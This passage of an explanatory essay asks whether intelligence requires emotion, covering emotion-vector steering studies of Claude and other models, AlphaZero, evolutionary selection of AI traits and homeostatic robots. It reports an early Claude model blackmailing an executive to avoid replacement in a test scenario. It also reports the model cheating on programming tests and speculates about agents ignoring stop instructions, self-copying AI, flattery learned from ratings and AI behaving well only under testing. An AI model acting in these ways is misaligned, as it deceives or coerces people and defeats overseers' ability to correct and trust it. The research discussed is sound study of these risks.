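To find out whether the vectors also affect what the model does, the researchers first measured its preferences. They asked it to choose between every pair of 64 activities, in both orders, for a total of 4,032 questions. They used the answers to give each activity an Elo score, the kind of rating used for chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated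 the "hostile" vector tended to score lower (−0.74).

The researchers then steered the model, which means adding or subtracting a multiple of a vector in its internal activations while it runs. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had won half its comparisons with a rival would win about 77 percent of them with "blissful" added, or 15 percent with "hostile".

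In another experiment, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 played Alex, an email assistant at an imaginary company. (The researchers didn't use the released version because it too often identified the scenario as a possible test.) The company's emails showed that another AI system was about to replace Alex and that the executive in charge was having an affair. The model blackmailed the executive 22 percent of the time. Adding a little of the "desperate" vector raised the rate to 72 percent, and subtracting the same amount of the "calm" vector raised it to 66 percent. Subtracting "desperate" or adding "calm" in the same amount reduced it to zero.

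Adding either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common, so these effects weren't simply a matter of good or bad mood. A small amount of "angry" made blackmail more common, but a large amount led the model to tell the whole company about the affair and so lose its leverage, much as anger can ruin a person's plans.

The researchers also gave the model seven programming tasks with requirements that could not be met without cheating. In one, it had to add up a list of 100,000 numbers about five times faster than Python's built-in method could. Most of the test lists contained evenly spaced numbers, which a simple formula can sum almost instantly. The model could cheat by writing a program that checked only a few numbers for even spacing before using the formula, so the program could give wrong answers for other lists. Across the seven tasks, the model cheated about 5 percent of the time with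 "desperate" at its lowest setting and about 70 percent at its highest. Raising "calm" from its lowest setting to its highest cut cheating from about 65 percent to 10 percent. The model's reasoning contained outbursts such as "What if I'm supposed to CHEAT?" when "calm" was turned down, but it could sound composed while cheating when "desperate" was turned up.

The vectors also activate without steering. In one long programming session, activation of the "desperate" vector rose when the model generated text about having used 501,000 tokens with work still to do. The hospital robot with a low battery was in a similar position.

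### Local emotions

Claude's emotion vectors are mostly local. They track whichever emotion matters for the words the model is reading or about to write. While Claude writes a story about a frightened character, they track that character's fear, and they may go back to tracking the assistant's own reactions when the story ends. By contrast, a person who has just had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence.

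Sofroniew and colleagues also tried to find a lasting emotional state. They trained a detector on dialogues in which a speaker hid one of 15 emotions, and it identified the right one about 76 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for guessing. But they didn't trust the detector, because on ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content. A language model can look back at earlier parts of a conversation, so it may be able to react consistently without anything like a lasting mood.

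The vectors seem to come mainly from pretraining. The same prompts tended to activate the same vectors before and after Claude's post-training, with a correlation of 0.83 for neutral prompts and 0.67 for emotionally difficult ones. Post-training made the model more "brooding" and "gloomy" and less "playful" and "enthusiastic". Sofroniew and colleagues stress that none of this shows that Claude feels anything.

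Wang and colleagues (2025) found similar patterns in other models. In *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, they traced emotional expression to particular neurons and attention heads, the components that draw on earlier parts of the text, which work together in what they call emotion circuits. According to the project's lay summary, they kept emotion words out of the input texts so that any differences in activity had to come from the emotion the model was expressing. Adjusting the circuits controlled the emotion in the model's writing better than instructions or ordinary steering did. They studied only six basic emotions, and only in English.

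*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated the first part of Anthropic's study on a version of Google's Gemma 2 without post-training. The main difference among the emotion vectors again ran from unpleasant to pleasant and matched people's ratings of the same words fairly well, with a correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.81 for Claude. A second difference, between calm and intense emotions, was less stable. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) found the same pleasant-unpleasant pattern in a newer Gemma model and in Apertus, whose training data are public. So these patterns aren't unique to Claude or to Anthropic's training.

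Hollowell also found much of the pattern in the model's word embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that stand for each token before the model considers any context. The correlation there with people's ratings of pleasantness was 0.48. A list of numbers that puts "grief" near "sorrow" and far from "joy" isn't an emotion, so a humanlike arrangement of emotion concepts is weak evidence that a model has emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues say they didn't find the arrangement surprising. The steering experiments are much stronger evidence, but neither replication repeated them.

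### Having an emotion or representing one

There are three main ways to interpret these findings:

- The models became highly intelligent without emotion, and the vectors contribute nothing to their abilities.
- The models have functional emotions that help them think and work.
- The models represent human emotions because they learned from human text, and use these representations to understand and imitate people.

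A model could also have learned about desperation from novels and then used what it learned to program better, so functional emotions could help a model even if they came from human text.

*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) makes a good case that the models only represent emotions. Human writing already contains the relationships between fear, anger, joy and shame, and a model could absorb these without having emotions of its own. Steering doesn't refute this, because concepts are supposed to affect what a model writes. Adding the concept of winter would probably make a model write more about snow, but that wouldn't show that the model was cold. Better evidence of emotion would be a state that tracks the model's own history and circumstances and that human emotion concepts can't fully explain.

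Sofroniew and colleagues reply that a language model does its work by playing the assistant, so whatever it uses to represent that character's emotions also affects its work. This is convincing about behaviour. An actor who robbed a bank while playing a desperate man would still have robbed it, whatever he felt. The model's representation of "desperate" also grew stronger as its token budget ran down. This is some evidence of a state that tracks the model's own circumstances, though the model may just have been predicting how a person with a deadline would react.

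Goldenberg and the psychologist James Gross, responding to Anthropic, doubt that the vectors are functional emotions. In people, the same emotion produces different patterns of brain activity at different times, so a single consistent pattern for fear looks to them more like a learned concept. They also require a functional emotion to reorganise the whole system, and they think the vectors don't do this because the model performs the same fixed sequence of computations for every token, whichever vector is active.

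The point about fixed computation is weaker for models that reason in writing, because they can use more or fewer tokens on a problem. In the New York University experiment with emoji mazes, pushing a model's activity towards good or bad changed how often it went back over its reasoning. A change like this affects how the model works as well as the tone of its answer. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) proposes a similar test, in which the vectors go beyond imitation if they reorganise the model's processing in ways that improve or worsen its performance.

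Claude's vectors are at most a partial case of functional emotion, which by the definition used so far changes attention, learning and choice. The vectors clearly change choice, but their effect on attention is uncertain. They don't change the model's parameters while it works, so any effect on learning lasts only as long as the conversation.

### What happens without them?

Raising a vector can show that it influences a model but not that the model needs it, just as loud music may change how someone drives even though they can drive without it. A better test would be to suppress the emotion vectors and measure what the model can still do, because the three interpretations predict different results.

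| If the models… | Mathematics | A long project with setbacks | Understanding people in a story |
|---|---|---|---|
| became intelligent without emotion | No change | No change | No change |
| have emotions that help them | Perhaps worse | Worse | Worse |
| only represent human emotions | No change | No change, unless it involves people | Worse |

One way to suppress a vector is to remove the part of the model's activity that lies along it. In the example with two numbers, where the vector for fear was (2, 0), activity of (4, 3) would become (0, 3). Removing any activity can damage a model, so a fair test must also remove a random part of the same size and compare the results.

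In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) removed the directions for eight emotions from two small Qwen models while the models judged whether tweets were positive or negative. This reduced the smaller model's accuracy by 2.4 percentage points more than a random removal of matching size did, and the larger model's by 1.1 points more. With film reviews, the extra losses were about 0.6 points, too small to distinguish from chance. The results fit the idea that models use emotion concepts to understand emotional text, but they don't show whether removing those concepts would make the models worse at mathematics.

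Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, come closer to testing that. They gave models impossible number puzzles and ordinary questions, repeatedly rejected the answers, and had another model rate the replies for frustration from 0 to 10. After eight rounds, more than 70 percent of conversations with Google's Gemma 3 scored 5 or more, and some replies turned into apologies and crying emoji. For every model tested outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families, fewer than 1 percent of conversations scored that high.

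They then trained Gemma on 280 pairs of replies to prefer the calm one over the frustrated one. Across all their tests, highly frustrated replies fell from 35 percent to 0.3 percent. The model did no worse than before on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and difficult reasoning. It also did no worse on a test of emotional understanding, which suggests that a model can become less distressed without getting worse at understanding people's emotions.

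Soligo and colleagues looked inside the model to check whether the training had only taught Gemma to hide its distress. Signs of emotion in its middle layers had also fallen, even when it processed highly frustrated text. Training only the later layers, nearer the output, hadn't worked well, which is further evidence that the successful training changed more than Gemma's wording.

This is fairly good evidence that Gemma's distress wasn't contributing to its ability, but it doesn't show that the model could work without any emotion, because the training targeted only negative emotions. The ability tests also consisted of separate questions, which may never have frustrated Gemma much, and emotion should matter most in long projects where things go wrong.

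The best evidence that emotions help comes from *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (2026), in which Sun, Li and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, along three scales: from unpleasant to pleasant, from calm to excited, and from powerless to in control. Moderate settings usually worked best. Steering the model toward mild excitement improved its results on logic, programming and mathematics by 4.7 percent compared with neutral. Steering it somewhat toward being in control improved its success rate on tasks with several steps by 28 percent. The best setting also varied by task, much as Minsky's theory of emotions as ways to think would predict.

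However, Sun and colleagues compared the neutral setting with the best of several others. If five settings were equally good, neutral would score best only one time in five, so some of the improvement could be luck. Steering random features had much less effect, which suggests that the chosen features do matter. But the experiment moved the model away from its usual state without removing emotion, and a feature that makes a model "in control" may just make it stop checking and give an answer.

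Other results suggest that emotion can impair reasoning. *TEMPER* (2026) tested four models on 900 mathematics problems. The models reasoned worse when the problems were reworded emotionally, and this rewording shifted their internal activity three to four times as far as neutral rewording did.

Emotion-like states can also change choices without affecting knowledge. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, found a direction corresponding to pain in all 25 open models they examined, including models without post-training. When they added it to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the model still answered about 69 percent of factual questions correctly. But when it had to press one of two buttons, it chose a harmful deletion over a harmless one 94 percent of the time. Elliot also kept his knowledge but made bad choices, although he had lost emotion, whereas the model had been given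 something like it. Testing only factual knowledge would not have revealed the problem in either case.

Nobody seems to have removed all the known emotion vectors from a leading model and then measured its performance on long projects. The results could be hard to interpret. Claude's "surprised" vector became very active when a user referred to an attached contract that wasn't there, so removing it might make the model worse at noticing mistakes. Such a decline would support the claim that intelligence needs the functions emotions serve, but not that it needs surprise in the human sense. If the model did just as well without the vectors, another part of it might have taken over those functions.

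On present evidence, language models don't need distress to do well on hard questions, and it is unclear whether milder emotions help them with longer tasks.

### Is learning from human writing a second route?

Even if language models turned out not to need emotions, a defender of the only-known-route claim could say that they still depend on human emotion indirectly, so they aren't another route to high intelligence. The models learned from people, whose curiosity, fear and ambition drove much of the discovery recorded in their books. As Gwern pointed out, an AI that learns from recordings of people can rely on them for much of the exploration.

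The opposite answer is that the dispute is about what an intelligent mind has to contain. A machine that works without emotions doesn't acquire them just because emotional people wrote the text it was trained on. Emotional people also design every computer and choose what to train it on, so if that kind of dependence counts, no machine that people build could be a second route to intelligence, however unemotional it was. No evidence about machines could then refute the claim that emotion is the only known route, but engineers couldn't use the claim to decide what to put in a machine.

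The defender is right that the models' knowledge came from human writing, and no one has yet shown that a machine can reach this breadth of ability without it. But it doesn't follow that the machine itself must have emotions to use that knowledge.

The models have also gone beyond what people wrote. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train them on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and programming, and a program that checks a proof has no emotions for the models to learn. If Moshkovitz is right that the construction in the Unique Games proof is completely new, the model can't have copied it from a human author, although it first learned mathematics from human authors.

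Learning from human text also weakens the evidence on the other side, because we should expect a model trained on novels and arguments to have emotion vectors whether or not they help it think. *how emotions affect llms*, from Luo Lab, a neuroscience laboratory at Stanford, calls it debatable whether a language model's emotional computations can teach us about those in animals.

### AlphaZero

Some machines have become extremely good at difficult tasks without learning from human examples. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, describe DeepMind's AlphaZero, which started with only the rules of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, and trained a separate network for each game by playing against itself.

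AlphaZero's neural network looks at a position and produces a probability for each legal move and a prediction of the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The program then searches through possible continuations. At each point it examines the move with the highest total of

average predicted result + *c* × *p* × √*N* / (1 + *n*),

where *p* is the network's probability for the move, *N* is how often the search has visited the position, *n* is how often it has tried that move there, and *c* sets how much the second part counts. After the game, training adjusts the network so that its probabilities move towards the moves the search preferred, and its predictions move towards the actual result. The improved network then guides the search in later games.

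The second part of the formula partly serves the purpose of curiosity, because it tends to steer the search toward moves it has rarely tried. If *c* is 1, *p* is 0.1 and *N* is 100, a move that the search has never tried gets a bonus of 1, but after nine tries the bonus is only 0.1. AlphaZero also adds some randomness to its choices during training so that it doesn't keep playing the same games.

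AlphaZero played chess better than Stockfish after four hours of training on thousands of specialised processors. In a later match of 1,000 games, it won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It trained without human games, so it couldn't have picked up fear or ambition from human players. It uses a prediction of how well it is doing, but this prediction, like the output of AlphaGo's value network, doesn't make the program generally hasty or cautious.

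AlphaZero is therefore a much clearer example of skill without emotion than any language model. It went from random moves to superhuman play without learning from emotional beings, and a simple formula directed its exploration. But like the other game programs, it had fixed rules and a goal its makers chose.

Language models have the breadth that AlphaZero lacks, but they learned much of it from human data. A system that became as broadly capable as a language model without any human data would clearly be a second route to high intelligence.

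## Would machines acquire emotions by having to compete or survive?

Animals probably have emotions because their ancestors had to stay alive and compete for food and mates. AI systems have done little of either. *The Values Of Artificial Intelligence* (Raza, 2015) says that only a fully Darwinian process could give a machine desires of its own. *The Selfish Machine* (Boudry, 2025) quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks that "in AI, intelligence and survival are decoupled." Machines might still acquire emotions if their circumstances became more like those of animals.

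### Natural selection without biology

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks AI systems already compete in the way natural selection requires. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread more than others. None of these conditions requires genes. AI systems differ from each other, developers build new versions from old ones, and customers adopt some more than others.

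Hendrycks adds that natural selection usually favours selfishness. He calls a trait selfish if it helps its bearer to spread, often at the expense of others, whether or not the bearer intends it. Male lions often kill cubs that other males fathered, which makes the mothers ready to mate again sooner, so a gene for kindness to all cubs wouldn't last long.

He expects something similar among AI systems. A system that is easy to switch off is less likely to survive than one so entangled in a company's daily work that switching it off would cause chaos. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" also has more options than one that must never break the law, so it will tend to get better results.

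Selfishness in this sense is not an emotion, though. A virus harms its host as it spreads, without feeling anything like greed or fear. *Tapes Together Strong* (2026) mentions that parasites also appeared spontaneously in Tierra, an experiment in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time. Those programs were much too simple to have emotions. Competition seems to have produced emotions only in creatures that had to make decisions as they went along, such as animals weighing hunger against danger. An AI agent that ran a business for months would be in a similar position, but the case for emotion would rest mostly on its limited time and conflicting goals, as Simon and Gros argued, and only partly on its rivals.

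Competition could also favour the appearance of emotion. Hendrycks points out that some people will want to protect an AI that exclaims "ouch!" or pleads with them not to turn it off, whether or not it is sentient. If pleading keeps a chatbot in use, selection will favour chatbots that plead, even if they feel no fear.

### Which version does the company keep?

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2024) accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that AI must therefore be selfish. They argue that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In the most Darwinian cases, variations are mostly small and undirected, offspring inherit traits only from their parents, and nobody chooses which individuals will reproduce. In AI development, by contrast, engineers make large changes on purpose, companies borrow each other's ideas, and people decide which systems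 to release.

The last difference matters most to Boudry and Friederich. Dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions, but breeders got rid of aggressive dogs, and many breeds are now meek and obedient. Domestication doesn't guarantee safety, because the outcome depends on what the breeders want. People have also bred dogs to fight, and an army might select the deadliest AI.

Suppose a company is choosing between two versions of an office agent. Version B finishes 84 percent of its tasks and always stops when someone tells it to. Version C finishes 86 percent, partly because it ignores the instruction to stop 10 percent of the time and carries on working. The Price equation, which Hendrycks calls the central equation for the evolution of traits, shows what happens next. If copying doesn't alter the trait,

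change in average trait = covariance of trait and number of copies ÷ average number of copies.

The covariance is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. On average, the two versions ignore the instruction 5 percent of the time. If the company builds its next two agents from C, the covariance is 5, the average number of copies is 1, and disobedience rises to 10 percent. If it builds them from B, the covariance is −5 and disobedience falls to zero.

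The equation works the same way whoever does the choosing, so Hendrycks sees little point in separating artificial from natural selection. But the choice determines whether the covariance is positive or negative, and a company that wants an obedient agent can get one by giving up two percentage points of performance.

Nobody has that option if the agents copy themselves. Suppose 1,000 copies of each version are loose on the internet and double in number every day. Administrators then delete 60 percent of B's copies each day but only 40 percent of C's, because C doesn't stop when told to. After ten days, about 107 copies of B and 6,200 of C remain. Boudry and Friederich call this AI "going feral", and they agree with Hendrycks that it would be dangerous.

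Hendrycks would reply that the company isn't really free to choose B, because a rival will sell C. Boudry and Friederich point to aviation, where competition made flying safer because passengers cared about safety and regulators insisted on it. They concede that AI is harder to regulate, since it has more uses and its workings are more obscure. Their answer seems fair as long as customers can see the difference. Unlike a plane crash, though, an office agent's disobedience may go unnoticed for a long time.

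The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels argue in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that even breeding AI systems under human control can go wrong, because people will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, and tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. If an agent ignores the instruction to stop in one of every 1,000 sessions on average, and a company tests it for 500 sessions, the chance that the tests miss the problem is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61 percent.

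Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replies that dog breeders also worked for thousands of years without understanding what went on inside their animals. That is true, but an AI might recognise a test and behave well only until it ends, which a dog can't do. Boudry and Friederich had already pointed out that an AI would hide selfish aims from its makers only if it already had some. So deception could explain how a selfish drive survives selection, but not how the drive arose.

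The two sides also disagree about how close AI is to evolving outside human control. Boudry's main example in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents rewrite themselves and the better ones produce more offspring. Boudry counts it as breeding because people chose the coding tests that determine which agents reproduce. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without permission by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledge that this behaviour didn't evolve, but say it makes uncontrolled evolution possible.

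Boudry also observes that cattle still kick when distressed because they inherited an instinct for self-preservation from their wild ancestors, and domestication never removed it. AI systems have no wild ancestors, but language models learn from the writing of people who fear death, so their developers may have to deal with something similar.

### Squirrels, beavers and flattery

AI systems get most of their traits from gradient descent, which differs from both natural selection and breeding. Choosing between finished versions plays only a small part.

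| | Natural selection | A company choosing versions | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Genes, which then build a brain | Which version the company keeps | The network's parameters |
| What succeeds | Leaving descendants | Good test results and sales | A lower error or a higher reward |
| What carries over | Genes, but not what the parents learned | The chosen version, along with its makers' methods | Everything stored in the parameters |

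Natural selection rewards staying alive in every generation, because an animal that dies young leaves no descendants, however good it was at everything else. Gradient descent rewards it only if the training task does. A network switched off after a training session gets the same score as one left running. But if engineers train an agent on long projects and count every interrupted project as a failure, training will strengthen whatever helps the agent avoid interruption. The agent could acquire a habit that works like self-preservation without ever having been in danger.

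Inheritance also affects which drives a machine is likely to have. A newborn animal knows almost nothing, so its genes have to supply a few general drives, such as hunger and fear, to guide it until it learns more. A new version of a network can start with every habit the previous version acquired, so it has less need for general drives and could instead have many narrow ones.

Yudkowsky and Soares give another reason to expect strange drives on the website of If Anyone Builds It. A squirrel hides nuts because it has an urge to, and probably not because it knows that winter is coming. Some studies suggest that squirrels fail to recover more than 70 percent of the nuts they hide, so an animal that planned how to survive and reproduce could hoard more intelligently. But planning takes a sophisticated brain, and the squirrel's ancestors had to get through the winter before they had one. Natural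 selection therefore gave squirrels a drive towards a proxy that usually went along with reproducing. Beavers have an even cruder proxy. They plug holes where they hear running water and ignore leaks that experimenters have silenced.

Gradient descent can also train a model to pursue a proxy for the intended goal. Suppose users ask an assistant about weak business plans, and rate honest criticism as helpful 50 percent of the time and praise 70 percent. Training on those ratings will make the assistant praise more, although the company wanted to reward help. Yudkowsky and Soares believe something like this has given language models a basic drive to flatter, which does harm when a user is close to psychosis.

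A model can have a drive to flatter, but it differs from the human one. People who flatter usually want something, such as a promotion or someone's affection, and they may despise themselves for it. The model's drive came from ratings, so it need not involve any such desire or self-contempt. It may not be an emotion either, since a tendency to praise people changes what the model writes but need not change its attention or learning.

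The comparison with squirrels is weak in one respect. Evolution produced proxies because animals had to act before they could understand, whereas a language model has already been trained on a vast amount of text about what helps people before anyone rewards it for being helpful. Training could therefore attach the reward to that concept directly. But Yudkowsky's smiley-face problem remains, since the ratings fit both helping people and getting them to say they were helped. Developers could make the intended drive more likely by improving the ratings, an option that had no equivalent in evolution.

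### Machines with something to lose

Competition is only one of the pressures that shaped animals. An animal with no rivals would still have to eat, stay warm and avoid injury. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed that engineers give robots a similar task. They observed that researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking whose goals they are. A robot that had to keep itself within safe limits would have a goal of its own, and they thought it might then care about what it did.

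Man and Damasio's robot would have a soft body with sensors throughout the material. It could register a small tear or a change in pressure as it happened, whereas a conventional robot with a hard shell may register very little until something breaks. It could also learn to connect what it felt with what it saw and heard at the time. The sight of a sharp edge would then matter to it because of what the edge could do to its body. Man and Damasio wanted the robot to be vulnerable because a machine that nothing can harm has no need to evaluate its surroundings for its own sake.

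Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin had already worked out, in 2014, how a learner could get its rewards from such needs. In a simple version of their idea, a robot's total need is the sum of the squared distances between its internal conditions and their targets, and

reward = need before acting − need after acting.

Suppose the only condition is battery charge, with a target of 80 percent. Charging from 40 to 50 percent reduces the need from 1,600 to 900, a reward of 700. Charging from 70 to 80 percent reduces it from 100 to 0, a reward of 100. The same amount of electricity earns the robot seven times the reward when its battery is low, much as food is more rewarding to a hungry animal. Charging beyond 80 percent would bring a penalty, so the robot has a reason to stop and do something else. This produces the shift from one reward to another that Sutskever credited to emotions and that an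 ordinary value function doesn't provide.

In 2022 Man, Damasio and Hartmut Neven described a simulated test of a homeostatic design, a neural network that learned to classify pictures of handwritten digits or clothing. What the network perceived could raise or lower its learning rate, so it had to recognise the pictures correctly to keep itself in good condition. The researchers then kept changing which label went with which kind of picture, so the network had to unlearn old associations and learn new ones. The homeostatic network adapted better than an ordinary one, and its advantage was greatest when the labels changed fastest.

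This result is encouraging for Man and Damasio, but it doesn't show that vulnerability caused the improvement. The homeostatic network's learning rate varied with its circumstances, and engineers can arrange that without putting the network at risk. The network also only sorted small pictures, which takes far less than high intelligence.

In 2024, Naoto Yoshida and colleagues studied a situation closer to an animal's, using deep reinforcement learning to train simulated creatures to keep their internal conditions near a target. Rewarding reductions in need worked better than the other reward formulas they tried. The trained creatures behaved differently depending on their internal state. In one that used vision, the parts of the scene that most affected its behaviour reflected what mattered for its survival. A state that changes both attention and choice in this way meets most of the requirements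 for a functional emotion, and the researchers did not have to program it separately.

Machines that have to maintain themselves would probably acquire something like hunger or caution. These states would suit the machine's needs, so a robot that runs on electricity and has no relatives would have little use for jealousy or disgust at rotten meat. The experiments don't show that self-maintenance is necessary for intelligence. AlphaZero and the leading language models became very capable without having to keep themselves running, because people pay for the electricity and replace broken parts.

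Whether anyone should build such machines is also debatable. Man and Damasio would give machines a self-preservation instinct, but Boudry wants AI systems to have no trace of one, so that they never resist being switched off. His model of perfect domestication is a cow in a Douglas Adams novel that wants to be eaten and recommends cuts of its own meat to the diners.

### Does staying alive create feeling?

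Damasio thinks feelings are the mind's expression of the state of the living body. Hunger, for example, is how an animal experiences a shortage of energy. On this view, feeling is part of how an animal with a mind regulates itself, and Man and Damasio expected their robots to have an equivalent.

Mark Solms, the neuropsychologist behind the burning-building example, goes further and thinks an animal can't keep track of its needs in this way without feeling. In his 2021 book *The Hidden Spring*, he argues that much of perception can happen unconsciously, but that an unfelt feeling is a contradiction. He also relies on evidence from the brainstem, which helps regulate the body. Children born with almost no cerebral cortex can still laugh and show anger, while small injuries to the core of the brainstem can put a person in a coma.

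This evidence suggests that, in people, feeling depends on some of the oldest parts of the brain, which lie close to the parts that regulate the body's vital functions. It doesn't show that regulation produces feeling. The body regulates its blood pressure and blood acidity without the person feeling it, and a thermostat regulates a room's temperature without feeling anything.

Solms can reply that these are routine jobs, and that feeling begins only when needs compete in an unfamiliar situation. But software can handle competing needs too. The hospital robot in an earlier section weighed its battery against a fire alarm by subtraction, and a more capable robot could learn to do this in situations its designers never foresaw. As with the delivery robot at the cliff edge, we can describe what the regulation achieves without mentioning feeling. Solms thinks such a description leaves out the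 animal's own point of view, while his critics conclude from it that the task doesn't require feeling.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth, who also connects feeling with staying alive, suspects that only living things can be conscious, which would rule out a program that merely simulates a body. If he is right, none of the homeostatic networks built so far could feel anything, however well they regulated themselves.

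If Damasio and Solms are right about where feeling comes from, a machine that had to keep itself going in an unpredictable world might well have feelings. Their theory doesn't establish that high intelligence requires feeling, because a machine maintained by people could still prove theorems without it.

### Does compassion come with intelligence?

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped to popularise the term "artificial general intelligence", has argued with Yudkowsky about these questions since around 2000. In October 2025 he published *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, a response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He accepts that a very intelligent mind could in theory have any values, but thinks that in practice certain kinds of minds develop certain kinds of values. Mammals are generally more intelligent than reptiles or earthworms, and tend to be warmer and more compassionate.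 Humans extend compassion more widely than most other mammals, and Goertzel thinks this is because their greater intelligence lets them empathise with creatures unlike themselves.

However, mammals also differ from most reptiles in their family and group life, which could explain their warmth. Every mammal mother feeds her young with milk, and many mammals live in groups whose members depend on each other. Mammals that didn't care for their young would have left few descendants, however intelligent they were. Octopuses are intelligent but mostly solitary, and they aren't known for kindness to one another. So compassion seems to follow family and group life more closely than intelligence, although lions are social too, and the males kill other males' cubs.

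Goertzel's argument is stronger when applied to people. People have to understand that a distant stranger or a farm animal can suffer before they can care about it, so intelligence can widen compassion they already have. But a person can also understand someone's distress without caring about it, as when a swindler recognizes a victim's loneliness and uses it to steal from them. Yudkowsky and Soares regard love and friendship as precious by-products of human evolution that a different process probably wouldn't repeat.

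Goertzel has a better argument that doesn't depend on mammals. He says people will build machines that start with some version of human values and the purpose of serving at least some humans, rather than pick an AI at random from all possible minds. Developers can already influence the behaviour of language models through training, which he takes as a hint that machines can learn values. This is a reasonable ground for hope, but if compassion came with intelligence, developers wouldn't need to train it in.

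Man and Damasio thought that someone would have to build concern for others into a machine. They suggested two provisional rules for a robot with feelings: to feel good and to feel empathy, so that harm to others would also feel bad to the robot. With only the first rule, the robot would look after itself but not necessarily others. Goertzel is designing his Hyperon system for moral agency and deep reflection, but says this doesn't guarantee that it will be safe.
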